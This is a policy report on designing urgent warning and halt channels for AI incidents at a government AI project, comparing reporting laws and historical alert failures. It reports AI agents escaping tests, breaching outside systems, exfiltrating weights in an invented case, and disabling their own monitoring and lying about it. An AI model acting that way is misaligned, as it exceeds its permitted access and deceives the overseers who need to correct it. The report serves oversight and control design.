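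The staff knew the truth for most of that time, so they needed a prewritten correction that any officer on duty could send to everyone who had received the alert. Better sensors would not have helped. A watch center for AI emergencies also needs prewritten corrections. If it tells ten laboratories to disconnect a model and then learns that the warning was false, it should be able to withdraw the order in a minute, without waiting for an officer to write an explanation.

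After its false alert, Hawaii began requiring two people to approve every test and live alert, according to the FCC's testimony to Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (Fowlkes, 2018). Other officers on duty had understood that the message was a drill, so a second person would probably have stopped the alert. This rule is reasonable for an alert to more than a million people, but not for a technician's call to a watch center. The FCC recommended that exercises stop using the phrase "This is not a drill", according to KALW's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018).

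### Two clocks at nuclear plants

American nuclear power plants have separate time limits for judging an emergency and for telling others about it. The following describes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as they stood in 2025. A plant must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes after its operators have instrument readings or other signs that a threshold has been crossed. It then has 15 more minutes to notify state and local authorities:

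t(declare) ≤ 15 minutes after the signs are available

t(notify) ≤ 15 minutes after the declaration

Suppose a plant takes 25 minutes to declare an emergency and three minutes to notify the authorities. It would meet a single 30-minute limit, but separate limits show that the decision took too long. The first clock falls between the two military rules for PINNACLE reports. It starts when an instrument shows a fault, even if nobody has looked at the instrument yet, whereas the Air Force's clock would start even if no instrument could detect the fault. In the invented case of the copied files, the first clock would start when the traffic appeared on a display that the technician was supposed to watch, rather than 20 minutes later.

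Under the rules, operators also may not use the 15 minutes as a grace period to fix the problem and avoid a declaration. Without this provision, a confident engineer would be tempted to spend nearly all of that time on a repair.

Each nuclear plant sets thresholds, such as a particular radiation level, in advance and assigns each threshold to one of four classes of emergency. *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (1980), by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, sets out actions for each class.

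| Class | Situation | Main actions |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may have declined, but the plant needs no outside help | Notify the authorities and assess the problem |
| Alert | Safety has declined substantially, or may have | Open the on-site technical and operations support centers |
| Site area emergency | Systems that protect the public have failed or probably will | Open the main emergency center and send out radiation monitoring teams |
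| General emergency | The reactor core is damaged or soon will be, and the containment could fail | Recommend evacuation or shelter for people nearby |

One person on each shift has the authority to start these actions immediately, without asking a superior. The classes save time because nobody has to work out a response after a warning arrives. But Pacific Command's aircraft shows how an automatic response can continue after the reason for it has gone, so each class should also have a quick way to stop its actions.

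### Stop authority

At a Toyota car plant, a worker who sees a defect pulls a cord above the assembly line. This turns on a light and calls the team leader, but the line doesn't stop at once. Liker's *The Toyota Way* (2004) explains that the leader usually has 15 to 30 seconds to solve the problem and cancel the signal before the car reaches the next work area. Otherwise that section of the line stops automatically.

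The worker doesn't need to persuade anyone that the defect is serious. In most organizations, work continues until a manager stops it. At Toyota, the line stops unless the leader decides it can continue, so it also stops if the leader is away or can't decide. Most pulls of the cord don't stop production, so workers can use it for small doubts without costing the company much.

The Department of Energy's 2006 worker safety rule gives workers a similar right. They can stop work without fear of reprisal if they discover an imminent danger or another serious hazard to employees, as long as they act responsibly and follow their site's procedures. The rule covers contractors at the national laboratories, many of whom may work on the Genesis Mission. But an AI agent that copies files to a server abroad puts no employee in physical danger, so the laboratories would need to extend stop authority to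 such cases explicitly.

If an agent is stealing data, the technician's button should stop it immediately, without the short delay that suits a defective door at Toyota. In 30 seconds, an agent on a ten-gigabit line can copy 37.5 gigabytes. The supervisor can decide whether to restart the agent once it has stopped.

### OpenAI's halt system

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central system for stopping OpenAI's models. The system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An engineer finding and shutting down each of a large job's processes separately would probably take much longer.

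The 35 seconds cover only the end of the acting step. Cutting the whole acting step in the invented case from 15 minutes to 35 seconds would have reduced the total delay from 280 minutes to about 266. Removing the technician's three hours of hesitation would have saved far more time. Even a quick order to halt has limits. At ten gigabits a second, an agent could send out about 44 gigabytes in 35 seconds. Stopping a model's output also does not necessarily stop a program that the model has already started on another computer, so the network connection may need its own cutoff.

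OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them. The halt system limits immediate damage by stopping output within seconds, while the 11-day pause gave people time to find out what had gone wrong and change the system before resuming. NORAD did not take that time in June 1980. It ran the faulty configuration on its live system again within three days, and bomber crews had to start their engines a second time.

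### What a mistaken halt costs

The cost of stopping an AI system by mistake depends on how long it stays stopped and what it was doing. Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, or $200,000 an hour. A 30-minute halt wastes $100,000. If the project saves its progress every hour and has to return to the last saved copy, it loses another half hour of work on average, which brings the total to $200,000. An 11-day pause would cost up to $52.8 million, although the project could use some of the idle chips for other work.

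| Mistaken response | Immediate cost | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one AI agent | A few minutes of work | Yes, by restarting it |
| Halt a large training run for 30 minutes | About $200,000 in this example | Yes, from a saved copy |
| Start the engines of nuclear bombers | Fuel and a disturbed night | Yes, unless it provokes an adversary |
| Tell a whole state that a missile is coming | Panic, injuries and less trust in the next alert | Only partly |
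| Launch nuclear missiles | Millions of deaths | No |

Halting a training run by mistake is expensive, but it is far less serious than a mistaken military response. A government project can therefore let a junior employee order the halt, though no sensible government would let one order an attack. A warning about a foreign AI system needs more care, because if officials respond with a cyberattack on another country's computing center, they can't undo it the way they can restart a halted run.

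Abruptly stopping an AI system that helps run a power grid, sort emergency calls or defend a network against hackers could do more harm than the suspected fault. If the Genesis Mission's platform is controlling a particle accelerator when someone disconnects it, the accelerator needs another system that can shut it down safely. Projects should find out in advance what happens when each system stops, and prepare a safe alternative, such as handing control to a person or to simpler software. Without one, the watch officer may have to leave the system running and restrict its access to outside networks.

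An attacker could also exploit an easy halt by forging an order to switch off an AI system that defends a network. The watch officer can halt an ordinary training run first and confirm the sender afterwards, but if shutting a system down would create danger, the officer should call the sender back before halting it. The call might take a minute, which is a long time during a theft of model weights, so the project needs to decide in advance which systems require a callback before a halt.

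## Deadlines for reporting AI incidents to governments

AI developers usually have days to tell a government why they halted a model, even if they can halt it in seconds. Reporting laws serve a different purpose from a fast escalation channel, because a regulator in Sacramento or Brussels can't switch off a model and mainly wants to learn what went wrong. But many developers have no other duty to report, and a government project might be tempted to copy these rules for its own staff.

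A 24-hour reporting deadline is useless if the rule doesn't cover the incident, or if the 24 hours start only after a month of investigation.

### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

On October 9, 2026, the leaders of the White House's AI task force said that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. They were responding to Anthropic's report that its models had misused government websites. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) contains the full statement.

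Despite its name, the Super Intelligence Force does not work only on AI that surpasses humans. A September 29 executive order told federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, when they mean AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order left the legal definition unchanged. A federal document about an "SI incident" may therefore concern a fairly ordinary AI agent.

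The task force called notification "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation", but it has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Its statement mentions no penalties and doesn't define an incident, specify when "immediately" begins or name an office that takes reports at night. Companies may still take the statement seriously because they want federal contracts and because one of the task force's leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue them.

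The task force adopted its charter on October 15 at its first official meeting, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. This started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is responsible for building a reporting system that should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. But the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*.

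By then the task force had apparently tried a softer approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a closed meeting in mid-November at which officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months for companies that report critical incidents. Its details may be unreliable, because Emergent sells software for building apps and the article places the meeting on both a Thursday and November 14, a Saturday.

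Even if the account is accurate, the advice would remove only part of the risk. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew and when could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Advice to federal agencies doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop private lawsuits. A company's lawyers will probably still want to read a report before it goes out, which would delay the warning.

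### What counts as a control incident

The day after the task force's meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published their ten practices for organizations that train or test advanced AI agents. NIST is the government's standards institute, and CISA is its civilian cybersecurity agency. The practices are voluntary, so any timing a company adopts from them is not a legal deadline. They are the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments in which companies test AI models, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

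The agencies define a control incident broadly. An agent's action can count even if the operator never wrote down the rule it broke, and even if nobody outside the company is affected. But if a hacker hides instructions on a web page and the agent follows them, the agencies don't treat the result as primarily a control incident.

They also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system causes the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's server causes both. An agent that makes an unauthorized payment or moves a machine it was not supposed to touch may cause only a control incident.

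The October definition filled a gap in NIST's earlier thinking. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May, had proposed two categories: attacks on AI systems, and harm from misuse or malfunction. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside server, without an attacker and before anyone was harmed, the event would not have fitted easily into either category, but it clearly fits the October definition.

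The new categories could still slow down a report if a technician tried to apply them at 3 a.m., since an agent sending files abroad looks the same whether it is acting alone or following a hacker's instructions.

Companies can also use channels in the guidance to tell all three agencies about near-misses, such as an escape that a firewall stops. Hoefer argues that these reports can show what repeatedly comes close to failing. But a company that runs thousands of tests a day could produce many of them. The agencies have left a severity scale for future work, so for now each company has to decide which near-misses are worth reporting.

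The guidance also advises companies to create a channel for outsiders to report problems. The owner of a website may notice an agent's strange behavior before the developer does. Responsibilities after a report are less settled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on the May workshop, lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as an area for future work.

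### California and New York

California's SB 53, a law in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

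The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

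Only the last kind of incident can qualify before anyone is harmed. If foreign spies copy a model's weights but nobody has been injured, the developer doesn't have to report the theft under this law.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

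New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, a fifth of California's usual limit. Under the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, the clock started when a developer learned of an incident or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, her office described the limit as 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred. A company that suspects an escape on Monday and confirms it on Friday would have until Thursday under the legislature's wording, but until the following Monday under the wording from Hochul's office.

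### Europe's graded deadlines

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The act does not set a deadline in days for these developers. Specific deadlines are in a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act.

| Type of incident | First report to the EU's AI Office |
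|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Unlike California's law, the code lists the loss of model weights as serious even if no one is injured. It also sensibly treats the theft of weights as more urgent than a death. The death is worse, but the thief may be about to use the weights against many people. Five days is still a very long deadline for reporting a theft that can take 13 minutes over a fast connection.

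The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. If a power grid fails and investigators take three weeks to trace the fault to an AI agent, a report on the 23rd day after the failure may be on time. Developers then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. GovAI objects that the EU's rules don't require an independent outside investigation after such a notification.

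### China's limits of a few hours

China's rules come closest to the speed of a fast escalation channel. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, issued them in September 2025, and they took effect that November. The rules are binding and cover cybersecurity incidents in general, including those caused by software faults. They apply only to incidents above a certain size, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal data.

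The rules set one deadline for the organization where the incident happens and, in the more serious cases, another for the office that notifies national authorities. The sum of the two is the longest time the rules allow before those authorities know.

| Who runs the network | First report | Onward report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 h 30 min |
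| Central government department | 2 hours | 1 hour | 3 h |
| Other operator | 4 hours | 1 hour | 5 h |

An organization that doesn't yet know the cause of an incident can send the basic facts first and add the rest later, much as American military units do.

The rules' main weakness for AI is their definition of a reportable incident, which covers damage to networks, systems and data. An agent that secretly switched off its own monitoring would probably not meet that definition if everything else kept working.

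### The rules compared

The table shows each rule's status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | First report due | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House statement | Demand with no stated penalty | "Immediately" | Not defined |
| SB 53, California | Binding | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Discovery |
| RAISE Act, New York | Binding from January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | Belief or determination that an incident occurred |
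| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet a binding duty | 2 to 15 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
| China's cybersecurity rules | Binding | 1 to 4 hours | When a large enough incident occurs |

In the invented case of the copied files, the technician saw the traffic at 2:20 a.m. and the warning reached the watch center at 6:00. A company that took those three hours and 40 minutes to notify a government would easily meet the American and European deadlines, and would even meet China's limit for ordinary operators. In that time, a terabyte of model weights could have gone out over a one-gigabit line.

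### Where the time went in three recent cases

Anthropic's disclosures in October give a rough measure of actual reporting delays. The company's model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered them in late September and told the State Department on October 8. The department processed none of the applications, and an official said the model had not hacked or compromised any of the department's systems, according to Curi and colleagues.

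In July, another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. According to Hoefer, Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September and told the police in early October.

In the third case, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

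The sources mostly give parts of months instead of exact dates, so the next table shows ranges. In the table, "late September" means September 21 to 30 and "early October" means October 1 to 9.

| Incident | Time to detect | Time to report after detection |
|---|---|---|
| Visa application, May | 113 to 152 days | 8 to 17 days |
| Visa applications, August | 21 to 60 days | 8 to 17 days |
| False tip to police, July | 52 to 91 days | 1 to 18 days |
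| Medicare portal, June | Part of a total of 63 to 121 days | Part of the same total |

At least 86 percent of the delay over the May application passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. For the police tip, the share was at least 74 percent. The immediate disclosure that the White House demands would have shortened only the delay after Anthropic found out.

The smaller part still took more than a week, and it is fair to ask why. Anthropic disclosed several incidents together, so it may have spent some of that time looking for others and checking what had happened. A short first notice, with details to follow, would have let the State Department search its own records in the meantime. The company had moved faster in July. After identifying incidents in which its models had hacked organizations, it notified those organizations in about three days.

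The Medicare case can't be divided this way without knowing when OpenAI noticed the breach. If its staff noticed in September, the failure was in monitoring. If they noticed in June, somebody kept the news from a government for two months or more, which is much worse. A reporting rule should therefore require both the date the incident began and the date the developer detected it, so that officials can tell these failures apart.

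Anthropic reported its cases even though they probably didn't trigger any of the deadlines in the earlier table. Nobody died, and no infrastructure failed. California's category for deceptive models would require evidence of a higher catastrophic risk, which incomplete visa forms probably don't provide. Developers may have missed many other cases. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think it's possible that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes occurred over the summer.

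### Which rules reach a government's own project

The White House addressed its demand to companies, not to federal agencies. State laws have little effect on a federal project, since states generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so an agency could write secrecy terms that stop a supplier from telling California about an incident. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

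The three agencies wrote the October practices for any organization that trains or tests highly capable agents, so a government laboratory could follow them now, though nobody can require it to.

Ordinary cybersecurity rules apply more widely. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023) require civilian executive-branch agencies to report incidents within one hour. CISA explains that the underlying law includes systems that contractors manage for an agency, so it should cover much of the Genesis Mission, which the Department of Energy runs largely through contractor-operated laboratories. The guidelines also move the analysis of causes to the end of the process, so an agency can report an incident before it knows why it happened.

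The legal definition of an incident includes attacks on an agency's data and actual or imminent violations of its security policies. An AI agent that ignored a laboratory's written limits on network access would arguably qualify, even if no hacker was involved. But an agent that behaved dangerously without breaking a written security policy might not.

However, the one-hour period starts only when the agency's top-level security team or IT department identifies the incident. In the invented case, the technician's three hours of hesitation would not count, nor would any time a manager spent deciding whether to tell the security team. Reporting to CISA under these guidelines is voluntary for everyone outside the civilian executive branch, so an AI project inside the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would depend on its own procedures.

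Two pending rules would add reporting duties for companies that work with the government or run essential services. One would give federal contractors 72 hours to report breaches of sensitive but unclassified data. It was nearly finished in October (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*). The other implements a 2022 law on critical infrastructure and would give companies 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. After missing the deadline Congress set, CISA expected to finish this rule by September 2026 (SC Media, 2026, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*). On November 10, the rule was still waiting for White House review (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

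China's rules are the clearest exception, because they set a fixed two-hour limit for central government departments, but the duty to report still falls on the department. None of the American or European deadlines includes a number that the technician who first sees the danger can call, or a rule that lets the technician call without asking a manager.

### What a deadline in days can achieve

A report that arrives after three days can't stop an agent that needed 20 minutes, but it may help people stop the next one. OpenAI's July disclosure came too late to help Hugging Face, but it prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's own break-ins.

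Suppose ten developers rent test environments from the same supplier, with the same faulty setting, and each suffers an escape once every 100 days on average. One of them discovers the fault. Until the other nine hear about it, the expected number of further escapes after d days is:

9 × d / 100

The expected number of escapes is 1.35 with California's 15-day limit, 0.27 with New York's 72-hour limit, and close to zero with a ten-minute warning. Cutting the limit from 15 days to three therefore prevents about one escape, and cutting it further to ten minutes prevents about another quarter of one. A deadline of a few days captures most of the benefit for a shared fault of this kind, but none of it when an agent is already copying weights.

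The calculation holds only if whoever receives the report immediately tells the other nine. California keeps incident reports out of public records, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized summary once a year. A developer that learned of the supplier's fault only from that summary could wait many months. The state can share reports with other parts of government sooner, but a duty to warn other developers would help more here than a shorter deadline.

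Deadlines can also improve preparation. To report within 72 hours over a holiday weekend, a company needs someone on duty who can recognize an incident, a list of the right officials and a lawyer who can be reached. It also needs logs that an agent can't alter, which the October practices recommend along with analysis of causes. A government project could use much of the same equipment and staff for an urgent channel, but its deadline would have to run from when a technician first becomes worried, instead of from when an institution has agreed that there was an incident.

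## Designing an urgent channel for a government AI project

A technician who becomes worried at 2 a.m. needs someone to call. Hastings-Woodhouse has proposed an urgent channel for a centralized AI project that combines messages modeled on CRITIC with a right for junior staff to halt training. Her proposal draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance.

### The Hastings-Woodhouse proposal

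In Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, a member of a technical team who discovered an imminent danger would write a cable. NSA would deliver it automatically to the President and the relevant project teams at the same time, ahead of less urgent traffic. She suggests NSA because it already manages classified communications. Most of the design comes from the 1979 description of CRITIC, and the main change is that contractors could send messages too. She would base emergency drills on the State Department's exercise, with its ten-minute target.

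Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the project's leadership, a Board of technical experts and named executive branch officials. They would also go to an internal audit team, which checks whether the project follows its own safety rules, and to a risk monitoring team, which estimates the chance of a catastrophe. The threshold for reporting a capability would be well below the one for stopping work, so leaders would hear about a problem while they still had time to choose a response.

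Any employee who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could also have a training run halted by asking a designated point of contact, the only other person who would have to cooperate. Senior staff would take turns in this role and would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had become persuasive enough to manipulate them. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people. The times in the table are her examples.

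| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Immediately | The employee asks for a halt, and the point of contact carries it out |
| Within an hour | The internal compliance and risk monitoring teams receive a report justifying the halt |
| Several hours later | If the threat seems credible, the matter goes to the Board and a designated senior official |
| Before a restart | The technical teams present evidence to the Board that continuing is safe, and the Board decides by a supermajority |

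The President could also order a halt. The order would go through the same point of contact, because Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centers to have no outside connections, which rules out a remote switch.

Her plan is unclear about what happens after an hour if nobody senior answers the phone. She wants senior approval for any longer halt, which suggests that training would restart without it, but she also wants the Board to see a safety case before training resumes. It seems safer to leave the run halted until someone with authority decides to restart it. In the earlier example of a training run that costs $200,000 an hour, eight hours without an answer would waste $1.6 million, which is a good reason to appoint deputies.

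Somani and colleagues' 2025 recommendations for RAND cover AI developers and governments in general. The researchers first want both groups to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Developers should then write well-defined escalation protocols and regularly train staff to use them. Governments should consider making incident reports mandatory and should set up disclosure channels that protect employees. The researchers also want rapid, flexible containment measures, because containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient.

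The two sets of recommendations agree on most points, but a project would still have to decide what the technician says on the phone, who answers, and what that person does in the next minute.

### The parts of the channel

The table supplies these details and the basis for each. Parts marked "Inference" do not appear in any published proposal described here, and the argument for them is based on the failures and arithmetic in earlier sections.

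| Part | Design | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Anyone who works on the project, without approval | Hastings-Woodhouse for contractors, CRITIC for sending without approval |
| First message | A phone call to the watch center, which then sends a written copy | OPREP-3 |
| Content | Five short lines | Inference from military first reports |
| Severity | Two levels, red and amber | Inference |
| Recipients | A fixed list, with a deputy for each person | CRITIC for the list, inference for the deputies |
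| Acknowledgement | A person repeats the level back, or the sender tries another route after two minutes | Inference from Flight 52 and the Air Force's five-minute rule |
| Watch center | A watch officer, an engineer and a halt officer at all hours | Hastings-Woodhouse for the halt officer, inference for the rest |
| Halt | Immediate and reversible, at any employee's request | Hastings-Woodhouse |
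| Follow-ups | Every 30 minutes, with a prewritten cancellation ready | Inference from OPREP-3 and Hawaii's false alert |
| Drills | Monthly and unannounced, with ambiguous evidence | Hastings-Woodhouse for drills, inference for their form |

A caller needs to give only what the watch center can't find out faster by itself:

| Line | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level | Red |
| 2 | What you saw, and when | At 2:20 I saw large files going to an outside server |
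| 3 | Which system, and where it is running | Agent 14, in the east hall |
| 4 | What you have stopped, and what is still happening | I have stopped nothing, and it is still sending |
| 5 | Your name and number | Lee, extension 4410 |

The example is about 30 words and takes around 12 seconds to say. It has no line for the cause, which can wait. The watch officer types while the caller talks, so the caller doesn't have to remember codes or addresses. If the caller can't fill in a line, the watch officer leaves it blank.

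Red means serious harm is happening or could happen within an hour. Amber means the matter can wait an hour but not until the next working day. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues need five levels because they want technical staff and executives to agree in advance on responses to a gradually worsening situation. A frightened technician only has to decide whether the matter can wait an hour, and should say red if unsure. The watch center can raise an amber call to red, but it can't downgrade a red call. If it thinks a red call is exaggerated, it can say so in a separate note.

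#### Who hears about it, and when

Hastings-Woodhouse would send each message to the President and the project teams simultaneously. Taken literally, this would wake the President whenever someone misread a log at night. This design also uses simultaneous delivery, but a red message goes first to desks where someone is already awake: the White House Situation Room, the security desk at each data center, and the duty officer at the company that supplies the model. The watch center then has ten minutes to look for an innocent explanation. If it finds none, it phones the project director and the Board member on call, and their deputies if they don't answer within two minutes.

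An officer who can't decide within the ten minutes allowed for checking has to make the calls. The national security adviser would normally judge whether to wake the President.

Each recipient also needs to know what the others will do. Mengesha (2026) argues that AI safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect the ability to coordinate a response. He proposes that organizations exchange their "if-then" plans in advance, including how each will reach a decision after receiving a signal. Such an exchange could have helped the Pentagon's duty officer in June 1980, when the conference he called to end a false alarm caused Pacific Command to launch an aircraft. Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends trusted emergency channels between AI companies and governments. It also recommends emergency powers that take effect under predefined conditions and are limited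 by courts and public scrutiny.

#### Staffing the watch center

The engineer is there because a watch officer with a military background may not know whether an agent's request for a password is alarming. Chatham House considers channels between technical experts and policymakers essential in a crisis, and putting an expert in the room is the most direct one. The engineer can't also be the halt officer, who needs to know how to stop the system but should have as little contact with the model as possible, for the reason Hastings-Woodhouse gives.

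Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If they spend a fifth of their time on leave, illness and training, each post needs 5.25 people, so three posts need about 16. At $300,000 each, they would cost $4.8 million a year, as much as one day of the $200,000-an-hour training run. A large project can easily afford this. A small laboratory in the Genesis Mission probably can't, and would have to share a center with others.

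#### Drills

Once a month, an exercise team could show a technician an ambiguous log and time every step until the halt. This would include the decision to call, which the State Department's exercise leaves out. Some of the logs should have innocent explanations, or staff will learn that every strange log in a drill is an emergency. A few drills should take place while the director is on a plane, to test whether the deputy answers.

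Leaders need practice as well. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play the President's senior national security advisers, who must recommend a government response to an AI crisis. The exercises begin with the advisers already in a meeting. A project could run one straight after a technician's drill, giving participants only what the technician reported and what the watch center found in the first hour.

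### Independence from the suspected system

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while doing routine coding work, and that one of them had falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In a fast escalation channel, the alarm, the message, the check on who sent it and the halt therefore must not depend on any system that the suspected AI can alter. No AI system from the same family as the suspected AI should sort the calls or summarize the evidence for the watch officer either.

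A government project should also decide what happens when its safety equipment breaks. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central halt system, which is built to keep working when other systems fail. If the halt system itself goes down, model output stops. A fault in it then wastes some computing time, whereas under the opposite default the models would keep running with no way to stop them. The same default would suit most of a government project, except for systems that are dangerous to stop suddenly.

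It is hard to make an urgent channel completely independent of AI, because engineers use AI to write much of their software, probably including some that a watch center would run. A project can at least keep the essential parts simple enough for people to inspect. A telephone, a printed list and a manual switch need very little software.

### An incident at 2 a.m.

This channel would change what happens in the earlier invented case, in which an AI agent copied files for more than four and a half hours. The agent is copying a terabyte of model weights over a line that carries one gigabit a second.

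| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The agent starts copying files to an outside server |
| 2:20 | A technician sees the traffic but isn't sure what it means |
| 2:22 | The technician calls the watch center and gives the five lines |
| 2:23 | The watch officer repeats "red", and the halt officer begins to stop the agent |
| 2:24 | The agent stops, and a separate network meter shows that the traffic has ended |
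| 2:25 | The written message goes to all the duty desks |
| 2:27 | One data center's security desk has not acknowledged, so the watch officer calls its deputy |
| 2:33 | The supplier's duty officer says the agent's task did not include a backup |
| 2:35 | The watch officer phones the project director, who doesn't answer, and the Board member on call, who does |
| 2:37 | The director's deputy answers |
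| 2:45 | The deputy orders a halt to every other agent that uses the same model and has outside access |
| 2:55 | The first follow-up reports that 180 gigabytes left the building and that the files were model weights |
| 3:24 | The internal compliance and risk monitoring teams have the report justifying the halt |

The agent stops after 24 minutes instead of 280. By then it has sent 18 percent of the weights, and a thief probably can't run the model with that little. Noticing the problem takes 20 of the 24 minutes, so only better monitoring could make the response much faster.

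The timeline also depends on the technician hesitating for only two minutes. With the original three-hour wait for a colleague, the halt would come at 5:22, more than an hour after the last file had gone.

Suppose that at 2:33 the supplier says the copying was a scheduled backup. The watch officer sends the prewritten cancellation to everyone who got the message, and the agent is running again at 2:34, having lost ten minutes of work. The director is still asleep, because the call was not due until 2:35. Somebody at the center thanks the technician and asks why the backup wasn't on the schedule that technicians can see.

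### Four supervisors or two routes

The same warning could go up an ordinary hierarchy of four supervisors, each of whom has to pass it on. If the sender has a 70 percent chance of reaching each one in time, and the chances are independent, the warning gets through with probability:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24 percent

Now suppose the technician has two routes to the watch center, such as a telephone and a separate text terminal, and each works 90 percent of the time. At least one works with probability:

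1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 99 percent

Part of this difference comes from assuming that each route is more reliable than each supervisor. But if a warning had to pass through four supervisors in turn, and each passed on 90 percent of warnings, only 66 percent would arrive. Two separate routes that each delivered 70 percent would together deliver 91 percent, because only one of them has to work.

The 99 percent is too optimistic if one event can block both routes. They may share a power supply, a telephone company or a watch officer who has gone to the bathroom. Let q be the probability of such a shared failure, and suppose each route still works 90 percent of the time overall. The chance that a route fails for a reason of its own is then r = 1 − 0.9 / (1 − q), and the chance that at least one route works is:

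(1 − q) × (1 − r²)

| Chance of a shared failure | At least one route works |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 2% | 97.3% |
| 5% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 90% |

With a 5 percent chance of a shared failure, about one warning in 19 is lost instead of one in 100. In the last row, the two routes always fail together, so the second adds nothing. An AI system that could interfere with both routes could cause a shared failure, most likely when somebody needed to report that system.

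Shared causes have the opposite effect on the hierarchy. If all four supervisors are reachable on the same nights, the chance of reaching all four rises from 24 percent to 70 percent. Even then, the hierarchy is less reliable than the two routes are in their worst case, at least with these numbers. A project can estimate its own numbers by calling people at 3 a.m.

### Secrecy and isolated networks

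A project like this would keep many of its activities secret even from people with high clearances. If an urgent channel reaches six desks, everyone on those desks would need clearance in advance, which adds perhaps a few dozen people who could leak something. That risk is real, but the alternative is to look for a cleared official during an emergency.

Some callers will lack clearance too. An electrician who sees someone carry a box of drives out of a data center should be able to report it without knowing what is on them. The watch center can give the supplier's duty officer only a name, a number and the urgency until a cleared person comes to the phone, which is the method used in the Air Force's CRESCENT EDGE reports.

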